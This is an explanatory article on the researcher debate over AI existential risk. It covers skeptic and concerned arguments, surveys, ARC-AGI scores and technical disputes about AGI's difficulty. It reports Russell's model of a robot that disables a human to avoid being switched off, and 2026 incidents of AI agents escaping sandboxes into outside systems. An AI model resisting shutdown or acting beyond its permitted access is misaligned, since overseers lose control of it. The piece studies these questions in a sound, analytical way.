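# Why AI researchers disagree about existential risk: how hard general intelligence is to build, and how fast capabilities are growing

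## What are the two camps, and what does each claim?

AI researchers disagree about whether AI could one day kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. One camp thinks the danger is remote because general intelligence is hard to build, machines far more intelligent than people are a long way off, and engineers will have time to make them safe. The other thinks the danger is serious enough to need urgent work because AI systems are improving quickly and nobody yet knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers. The argument is decades old, but it became mainstream news in September 2026, when researchers at leading AI companies resigned with public warnings.

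### Terms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's power over its future. Such a loss would occur if machines governed people who could never again overrule them, even if nobody had died. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would not be existential, because the survivors could rebuild.

A capability is something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone wants it done. Alignment means making a system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. A system may be able to break into a bank's computers and still leave them alone because its developers trained it well. Researchers concerned about existential risk fear systems that are very capable but poorly aligned.

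Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can. Superintelligence is AI that is "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". That wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the term common, and is quoted in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses AGI more strictly, for a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to an opinion piece in Financial Express. Two people who predict different dates for AGI may therefore have different systems in mind.

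Skeptical researchers think existential risk from AI is very low, or too distant to guide present policy. Concerned researchers think it is high enough to be an urgent priority. Opinions vary within each camp, and McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides.

### The two arguments

Statements that skeptics have made in recent years combine into an argument with four steps:

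1. General intelligence requires abilities that present methods do not produce, above all an understanding of the physical world.
2. Nobody yet has a method that does produce them, and AI advances gradually, field by field. Superintelligence is therefore distant.
3. Engineers make a technology safe by building it, finding its faults and correcting them. A slow arrival gives them time to do this.
4. Existential risk from AI is therefore very low, or too far off to guide policy now.

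Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now head of the start-up AMI Labs, gave nearly the whole argument at a press event in Seoul on October 12, 2026. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that AI, outside mathematics and software development, still only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. He said that systems that depend on their training information do not understand the real world well enough, and that robots will need a new kind of AI that takes in its surroundings and predicts the next action. He also argued that no all-powerful system can appear overnight, because progress comes gradually in many separate fields. He thinks developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft, given proper safety standards.

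Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, attacks the idea of superintelligence itself. In a conversation with Cerf, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), he called it "a science-fiction term". Jordan understands Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known of the concerned researchers, to argue that scientists will work out how the brain computes, rebuild it in silicon, make as many copies as they like and pool what the copies learn, so that intelligence grows exponentially. Jordan finds none of those steps credible.

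One defense of the third premise does not depend on when superintelligence arrives. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that somebody builds one. They argue that it would still depend on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, and would presumably want to keep them alive. To do without people, it would need a fully automated economy, from the mines to the chip factories. Each large step towards such an economy would give people a chance to see the danger and intervene.

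The concerned researchers' argument has five steps:

1. AI capabilities are rising fast, and nothing known will stop them at the human level.
2. Alignment grows harder as capabilities rise, because a more capable system can find more ways around its instructions and people can check less of its work.
3. Safety research may not catch up before somebody builds a system able to take control, particularly while developers are racing one another.
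4. People might be unable to reverse a failure at that level.
5. Existential risk from AI is therefore high enough to be an urgent priority.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, stated the second and third steps bluntly in September 2026. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and that Anthropic is not clearly on track to get one. He was answering Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company. Coxon emphasized competition, writing that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "are locked in a race to get there first". Hinton stated the fourth step when he told the Guardian that humanity gets no second chance if AI goes wrong and takes over, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese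 account of the interview.

Leading figures in both camps agree that the AI systems of 2026 cannot take over the world. LeCun said in Seoul that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and Hubinger rates the extinction risk from present chatbots as low. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment chaired by the concerned researcher Yoshua Bengio, reached the same conclusion about deployed systems, according to IBTimes Australia. LeCun's remark is true, but it does not address worries about future systems. He would also have to argue that those systems are far away or easy to control.

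### The three Turing laureates

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on deep learning. Today's AI is built with this method, which trains neural networks with many layers. The three researchers know the technology equally well but have drawn different conclusions about its existential risk.

On September 9, 2026, the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton whether he would put the odds of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%. He replied that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate" (NDTV Profit, *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable*, 2026), but that nobody knows how to estimate it. He also said it would be "very foolish" to assume a figure as low as 1% (NDTV, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*). His time horizon has shortened from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20, and now to perhaps ten or fewer (Infobae, *Quizá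 en 10 años o menos*, 2026).

In the Guardian interview, as 凤凰网 reports it, Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20% over the next few decades. That is a longer period than the BBC asked about, so the two figures don't mean he changed his mind. Neither figure comes from a calculation. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's number had no scientific basis. Hinton more or less conceded this, saying that he wasn't making a prediction, only conveying that something extremely serious might really happen, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over.

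Bengio's recent warnings focus on agents, AI programs that take actions on their own, and he tends not to put a percentage on the risk. He told the news agency AFP on September 15 that humanity is "losing control" of the technology, and he named the destruction of humanity as the extreme case (*‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, The Straits Times). But he thinks people can still build safeguards. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to design trustworthy AI, and Canada and Germany have since awarded it CAN$300 million.

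LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline applies "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article the phrase refers to recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, adds from the same interview that LeCun worries more about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out. In line with his diagnosis, LeCun's research program at AMI Labs works on world models, systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He expects them to overtake language models such as those behind today's chatbots.

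### Who stands where

Skeptics claim that superintelligence is far off and that engineers can make it safe. A researcher can believe either claim without the other, so there are four possible positions.

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is tractable |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | Hinton: perhaps ten years or fewer. Bengio: perhaps a few years. Hubinger: more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, and no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Hassabis (tentatively): AGI a few years away, with a global watchdog to govern it |
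| AGI is far | Russell in 2016: superintelligence more than 25 years away, and the control problem unsolved | LeCun: present methods fall short, and safety standards will suffice. Jordan: superintelligence is science fiction, and the incidents come from bad engineering |

Some of these placements are firmer than others. Financial Express reports Hassabis's timing and his call for a watchdog led by the United States, but no judgment from him on how hard alignment will be. His call for governance rather than a halt suggests that he thinks the problem is manageable, but this is only an inference. LeCun and Jordan are in the lower row because they deny that present methods lead to superintelligence, not because they have named a year.

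Several people fit no cell because their views do not depend on when advanced AI arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die, whenever that happens. Huang calls predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense" and treats failures of AI systems as an engineering problem. Richards and colleagues rely on checkpoints that would work in any decade.

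Timing does not settle the question of danger, because a researcher can expect general intelligence soon without thinking it dangerous, or think it dangerous but far off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this point in 2016.

### Ten years of public argument

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, was an early and prominent skeptic. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes his argument that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". In March 2016 he had the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ask 193 of its fellows, senior members elected for their contributions to the field, when we will achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. According to AI Impacts, none of the 80 who replied chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25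 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni called anything past 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat.

Russell had answered "more than 25 years" when Etzioni's survey asked when superintelligence would arrive, and he objected to having his answer counted as evidence that he was unworried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had asked nothing about danger. They added that Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence being imminent, and that Bostrom thought experts' typical forecasts gave too little weight to late dates. They compared dismissing the risk to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years away. In their account, the danger comes from deploying a machine more intelligent than the humans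 who specified its objectives, with unpredictable and perhaps irreversible results. Etzioni replied that claims about risk should rest on data, and apologized for having quoted a personal insult to Bostrom. He did not defend the inference that superintelligence is harmless if it is distant, and Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument on that point.

In October 2019, the debate moved from when advanced AI might arrive to how it might become dangerous. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Russell answered on Facebook with the argument from instrumental goals, which an agent adopts because they help it achieve whatever other goals it has. The thread is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

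Russell's example is a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions to maximize its reward. A robot earns a reward, R, only by fetching coffee. A human will switch it off first with probability p, unless the robot presses a button that disables the human. The robot's expected reward is (1 − p)R if it leaves the button alone and R if it presses it. R is larger whenever p is above zero, so the best policy includes pressing the button, even though the robot gets no reward for surviving.

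LeCun's main reply was that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a superintelligent machine without safeguards in its objective. In the example, designers would add a penalty c for disabling the human, and the robot would press the button only if pR exceeded c. He also argued that the robot would have no reason to survive once it had delivered the coffee, that designers can add new terms to an objective when problems appear, that any machine is vulnerable to physical attack, and that a specialized guard machine would defeat a rogue general-purpose machine with similar computing power.

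The mathematics of the coffee model supports both men. Russell's result holds for the model as he defined it, and a large enough penalty removes it. But as Richard Mallah argued in the same thread, there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective. The model contains one harm and one penalty, while a real system could do damage in ways its designers never listed and so never penalized. Russell's example was Facebook, LeCun's employer, which had tuned its platform to maximize clicks and later dropped that target because it was wrong. LeCun drew the opposite lesson, that companies notice bad objectives and change them.

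Bengio, who moderated, thought the central question was whether people can handle misaligned objectives. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, while Russell was not. Bengio's position then was milder than it is now. He believed that such machines were "not for tomorrow", and that researchers had tools which might lead to a solution, "or maybe not". He changed camps after his timeline changed, and by 2026 he was saying that AI he had expected in decades or centuries might be a few years away.

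In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and other leading researchers signed it. The headline of *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quotes LeCun calling the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". A week after that article, he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell faced Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in a Munk Debate, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience agreed with it at the start. The organizers, Munk Debates (2023), reported that only 3 percent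 changed their opinions, while the blog Global Nerdy reported that LeCun and Mitchell gained 4% and won. On either count most of the audience still backed the motion, and the vote measures how well four speakers persuaded one self-selected crowd.

By the autumn of 2026, the camps were arguing over real incidents. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other companies then disclosed incidents of their own. Yeni Şafak's *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat* reports that Bengio told the Canadian broadcaster CTV the summer's events showed developers were building AIs with "their own goals that go against the intentions" of their makers. LeCun and Jordan both blamed bad engineering. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", inside sandboxes (sealed test environments) that were "leaky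 and horribly designed".

In his 2019 reply to Russell, LeCun argued that competent people would not leave out the safeguards. That fits poorly with his current claim that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. He answers that a leaky sandbox is an ordinary fault that can be fixed in the usual way, and he calls the incidents "totally preventable".

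## Why do skeptics think general intelligence is hard to build?

LeCun can treat a leaky sandbox as an ordinary fault because he expects engineers to have years to fix such problems. That expectation depends on general intelligence being hard to build, and skeptics have different reasons for thinking it is. LeCun believes language models cannot learn enough from text. Melanie Mitchell, who argued beside him in the Munk Debate, thinks researchers misjudge their own progress. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that most tests of AI measure the wrong thing. A group of cognitive scientists claims to have proved that no machine can learn human-like thought from data in a feasible amount of time.

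### Text and the physical world

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* describes the model as a mathematical function that takes the tokens so far and gives a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one of these, adds it to the end of the text and applies the function again. Researchers call such models autoregressive because each output becomes part of the next input.

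LeCun thinks a system trained this way will not learn how the physical world behaves, so it cannot predict what its actions would do and therefore cannot plan. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, which the post *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* quotes at length, he compared the data a large model and a child receive. The model had trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, with about 20 megabytes a second arriving through the optic nerves. By his estimate, that comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, fifty times as much data as the model received.

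But bytes are a poor measure of knowledge. What a person sees barely changes from one moment to the next, while a page of text condenses what somebody took years to learn. People born blind receive far less sensory data than sighted people and still become generally intelligent. LeCun answers that the repetition is useful because a learner finds the structure of the world by predicting one part of its input from another.

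LeCun defended the same position in a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind. The Decoder reports that Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a very simple rule produced complex organisms at a large enough scale. Brown noted that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems absent from their training data, and that they seem to develop internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. LeCun granted that the models have superhuman knowledge in text form, but he objected to the step from text to the world, because a model can assign a probability to each token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next moment of a street scene.

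Evidence from robotics counts against the strong form of LeCun's claim. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5.2 could control physical robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained for, including solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). On RoboDojo, a public test in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, the model beat other leading models and most systems designed specifically for robots. These are a company's claims about its own product, and selected videos of successes don't show how often the model fails. Still, a model built on text prediction has acquired some physical skill, which LeCun's argument gave little reason to expect.

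### Do errors compound?

LeCun's best-known technical argument concerns the length of answers. In posts collected on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always err"), he lets e stand for the probability that any one token leaves the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Better training makes e smaller but cannot make it zero. LeCun concluded that researchers would have to give up autoregressive generation altogether. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his verdict from a set of 67 slides: "They are not controllable."

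| Chance of error per token | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.001 | 37% | 0.0045% |
| e = 0.0001 | 90% | 37% |

A tenfold cut in the error rate therefore allows answers ten times as long at the same reliability. If the formula were right, developers would have to keep cutting the error rate to lengthen the tasks their systems could finish.

The algebra is correct, as Miranda (2026) accepts in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. But it describes a real system only if errors are independent and the system can never recover from them. Programmers constantly make mistakes but still produce working programs, because they run the program, see it fail and fix it. An AI system can do the same if it receives feedback showing that it has made a mistake.

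Suppose a system with e = 0.001 writes in blocks of 1,000 tokens, checks each block and rewrites any that fails. Each attempt succeeds 37% of the time, so the system produces a good block within ten attempts about 99% of the time. An answer of 10,000 tokens needs ten good blocks, and its chance of success rises from 0.0045% without checking to about 90% with it. The average block takes fewer than three attempts. The calculation assumes that the check is never wrong and that a second attempt doesn't repeat the mistake of the first.

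Real systems have long performed better than the simple formula predicts. AI agents now finish some tasks that take skilled people many hours, and a long run can involve 100,000 tokens or more. With e = 0.001 and no recovery, a run of that length would succeed less than once in 10⁴³ attempts. Either errors that would ruin a run have become extremely rare, or the systems repair most of them.

But correcting errors requires a reliable way to find them. A programmer can run tests, and a mathematician can use software to verify each step of a proof. No comparable check exists for a business strategy or a diplomatic negotiation, where an error may take months to show. When LeCun said in Seoul that AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge, he made an exception for mathematics and software development, the two fields where work is easiest to check. His argument is strongest for work that nobody can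 check quickly.

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives a more careful version of the theory. He argues that every generative task has a ceiling on reliability, set by how much the available context can reduce uncertainty about the right output. More context would remove some of the shortfall, and some comes from ambiguity in the task itself. Generating output token by token lowers the ceiling further, at a rate that depends on how strongly the tokens are correlated. This last point partly supports LeCun, but the basic ceiling applies to every kind of model, including the kind he wants to build, and to people given the same information.

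### What LeCun would build instead

LeCun's alternative starts from energy-based models. Such a model gives a whole answer a single score, called its energy, which is low when the answer fits the question and high when it does not. The system then searches for a low-energy answer, so it can revise any part of the answer before giving it.

*Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains a drawback of this. To turn energies into probabilities, one divides exp(−E(x)), where E(x) is the energy of answer x, by a constant Z, the sum of exp(−E(x)) over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens, that sum has 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ terms. An autoregressive model avoids this sum by comparing only 50,000 options at each step, or 50 million in all, but it must commit to one token at a time. The post argues that neither approach eliminates the difficulty Z creates, and that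 most proposed alternatives only move it elsewhere.

In 2022, LeCun published his own design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Given video of a car nearing a junction, a model that predicts the next frame pixel by pixel has to guess how every leaf in the background will move. A JEPA instead converts each frame into a list of numbers that summarizes it, and learns to predict the later summary from the earlier one. The summary can leave out the leaves' unpredictable movement and keep the car's position and speed. Designers have to prevent the system from giving every frame the same summary, which would let it predict perfectly without learning anything.

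A planner can then use the trained model to predict the summary that would follow each action in a proposed sequence. It scores the final state against a goal and searches for a better sequence before acting. The safeguards that LeCun described to Russell in 2019 would be additional terms in that score.

The evidence for the design is thin so far. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that in December 2025 LeCun and several future colleagues published VL-JEPA, a model of 1.6 billion parameters that handles images and text. It matched the best comparable models of 2 billion parameters on visual understanding and needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. This efficiency gain at a very small scale is far from a demonstration of general intelligence. AMI Labs launched in March 2026 with $1.03 billion in funding but no product or research result of its own. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun,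 said the project "starts with fundamental research", according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Six months later Michael Rabbat, who leads its work on world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" (ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026)).

Six months is too short to count against fundamental research. Meanwhile, a rival has cast doubt on LeCun's claim that developers must choose between language-model methods and world models. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), which generates and reconstructs three-dimensional scenes, is autoregressive, like language models. World Labs says that Atlas improves with more computing power and expects it to keep improving, much as language models did. LeCun would object that Atlas generates images, which his design deliberately avoids. But if Atlas works as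 well as the company claims, developers may be able to build useful world models by extending methods they already have.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) examines why AI researchers have so often been overconfident. Since the 1950s, the field has repeatedly gone from optimism and heavy investment to disappointment and funding cuts. Mitchell blames a limited understanding of intelligence, and describes four fallacies that follow from it.

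Skeptics question the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that a champion Go program is a step towards common sense. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked this reasoning by comparing it to a monkey that climbs a tree and thinks it is on the way to the moon. The objection was stronger in 2021, when most impressive systems did only one thing, than it is now that a single model writes software, solves mathematical problems, plays unfamiliar games and moves a robot's arms. But the abilities of such models remain uneven. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz reports, and a jagged system may do badly at something a task requires.

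The second fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers did well on intelligence tests but badly at perception and movement that a one-year-old can manage. Of Mitchell's warnings, this one has held up best. Anthropic's account of Fable 5.2 credits it with solving two open problems in theoretical physics, and also shows a robot unscrewing a bottle cap as if that were a comparable achievement. This pattern is less reassuring about existential risk than it may seem, because the abilities that most worry concerned researchers, such as breaking into computers and doing AI research, are the abstract kind, at which machines are improving fastest.

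The computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the term "wishful mnemonics" in 1976 for the habit of naming parts of a program after human abilities, and Mitchell made this her third fallacy. Her example, in a talk summarized in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), was a program that extracts information from texts. People naturally say that the program is reading, and then assume that it does what human readers do. The habit persists in the names of tests, since a high score on a benchmark with "AGI" in its title sounds like the arrival of AGI. The remedy is to look at what a system did, such as producing a proof that survives checking or carrying out a real break-in to a company's computers, because these results are the same whatever one calls the process behind them.

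The last fallacy is that intelligence resides entirely in the brain. Mitchell drew on research into embodied cognition, the view that thought depends on the body, feelings and social life. She doubted that anybody could separate pure rationality from these, and so doubted that a superintelligence could coldly pursue an arbitrary goal. Language models have no bodies and yet do much intellectual work, but they learned it from the writings of people who had bodies. Their abilities so far show that a machine without a body can have many of the products of embodied thought, but it is still an open question whether it can have all of them.

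### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet offered a way to test for generality directly, based on a distinction between skill and intelligence. Developers can give a system any amount of skill at a known task by supplying more training data or building in more knowledge. A chess engine, for example, excels at chess but can't do anything else. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a system is more intelligent if it masters more varied and unfamiliar tasks with less built-in knowledge and practice.

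He published a test to go with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be that the largest shape changes color, or that every line extends until it hits a wall. The test-taker then sees a new first grid and has to produce the second exactly. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so other knowledge gives little advantage. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder rules.

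ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with games. At each turn, the player receives a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colors and a set of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment, work out what the objects are and what counts as winning, and then plan.

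The score depends on economy as well as success. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the foundation had ten people play each game for the first time and took the second-best as its standard. A level then earns

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1% for that level. This punishes systems that try every move until something works.

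Scores on all three versions of ARC-AGI rose quickly. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best result on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition. Several 2026 models reach 98.5% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. The winning competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% in 2025 and 91% in 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 95% outside the competition. ARC-AGI-3's games went from nearly impossible to nearly solved within six months.

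| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its moves. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Another harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). Headlines compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different test conditions.

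The standard harness is a fairer basis for comparing companies, but the adapter gives a better idea of what a deployed system can do. Using the adapter also seems reasonable, since human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. OpenAI made this case in July, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, and Chollet largely accepted it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he allows general-purpose settings available to every customer, but rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

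There is a good reason for the ban. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-crafted harness and scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they did not. The first score mostly reflected the designers' intelligence. Zeng and colleagues later built a more general harness, which has a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. They report a score of about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without any change to the models. ARC Prize has not verified that figure.

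Later models have only partly narrowed the gap between the harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard harness with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that harness and 100% with the adapter.

### What the ARC scores prove

Soon after ARC-AGI-3 launched, when the best models scored below 1%, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI (Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*). By that standard, the later jump in scores was real progress. An early ARC Prize analysis of 160 games had traced the failures of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to three recurring kinds of reasoning error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Within months, newer models had mostly overcome these errors.

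Astra's play also bears on LeCun's claim that language models cannot plan or model a world. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, invented a shorthand for tracking their state, and used it to plan. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median human. This shows that Astra can model a new environment and plan in it, at least in simple cases. The games are small, tidy worlds of colored squares, however, and success in them does not show that a model understands friction or spilled water.

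ARC Prize has not declared AGI, and ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports its position that saturating ARC-AGI-3 does not prove AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, but ARC-AGI-3 covers only closed games. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that AGI still needed new ideas. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, will look for what the organizers call the invention gap, the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones.

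Critics may see this as moving the goalposts, since the foundation replaces each test once machines pass it. The foundation can reply that it always described the series as a measure of the remaining gap. A more serious problem with taking the scores as proof of human-like learning is that Chollet's definition includes all the experience a system needed, while the ARC-AGI-3 score reflects only its actions during the game. A model may have practiced on thousands of similar puzzles beforehand. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar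 way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of pure deep learning, responded to Astra on the day of its release. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it impressive and apparently a genuine advance. He also claimed vindication, saying that a leading system was now building the explicit symbolic models of the world that he had long argued AI needs. His main reservation was that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust this ability is. He expected Astra to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

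Marcus is right that robustness is the important unknown. His claim of vindication is harder to assess because OpenAI has said little about how the system works. If its engineers built in symbolic machinery, he was right about what deep learning lacked. If the symbols emerged from training, he was right that they matter but wrong that ordinary deep learning would not produce them. Either way, an obstacle that skeptics used to cite is now smaller.

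### A proof of impossibility?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues presented what they believe is a mathematical proof, which test scores could not refute, that learning human-like behavior from data is intractable. This means that the computation needed grows too fast for any realistic machine. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, for instance, then n = 100 takes about 10³⁰, and a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need some 40,000 years.

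Their proof concerns a problem they call AI-by-Learning, and a critical paper, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), sets it out. An engineer can draw examples from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with a behavior that a human might show in it. From these the engineer must find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, whose behavior is human-like more often than chance. If B is the set of all possible behaviors and Bₛ the set of human-like ones in situation s, random guessing succeeds with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. The program has to satisfy

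Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

where ε(n) may be tiny, provided that it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some power of n. The engineer's method may also fail most of the time, so long as its chance of finding such a program is not negligible in the same sense.

Van Rooij and colleagues made these terms generous on purpose, reasoning that if the task is intractable even under ideal conditions, real engineers have no hope. They then showed that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists already believe to be intractable. The problem is to decide from samples whether some short program predicts them perfectly or no short program does better than guessing. To solve it, one would run the fast learning method on the samples and test its output on fresh ones. Success would mean that a pattern existed, and repeated failure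 would mean that it did not. Since no fast method should be able to do this, no fast learning method exists. They called the result the Ingenia Theorem and concluded that, in practice, nobody can build human-like AI by learning from data.

The critics' main objection concerns the distribution D. The proof needs a learning method that works on any distribution, including ones built to hide their patterns as well as a good cipher would. But human behavior is one particular distribution, full of regularities that a learner can exploit. Nobody has yet repaired the proof, which would require defining "human-like" precisely, showing that the resulting data are as hard to learn as the worst cases, and accounting for the biases of real learning systems, which find some kinds of pattern far more readily than others.

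Neural network training is a well-known parallel. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that training a network with only three nodes is intractable in the worst case. Engineers have since been able to train networks with billions of connections because the data they care about are nothing like the worst case.

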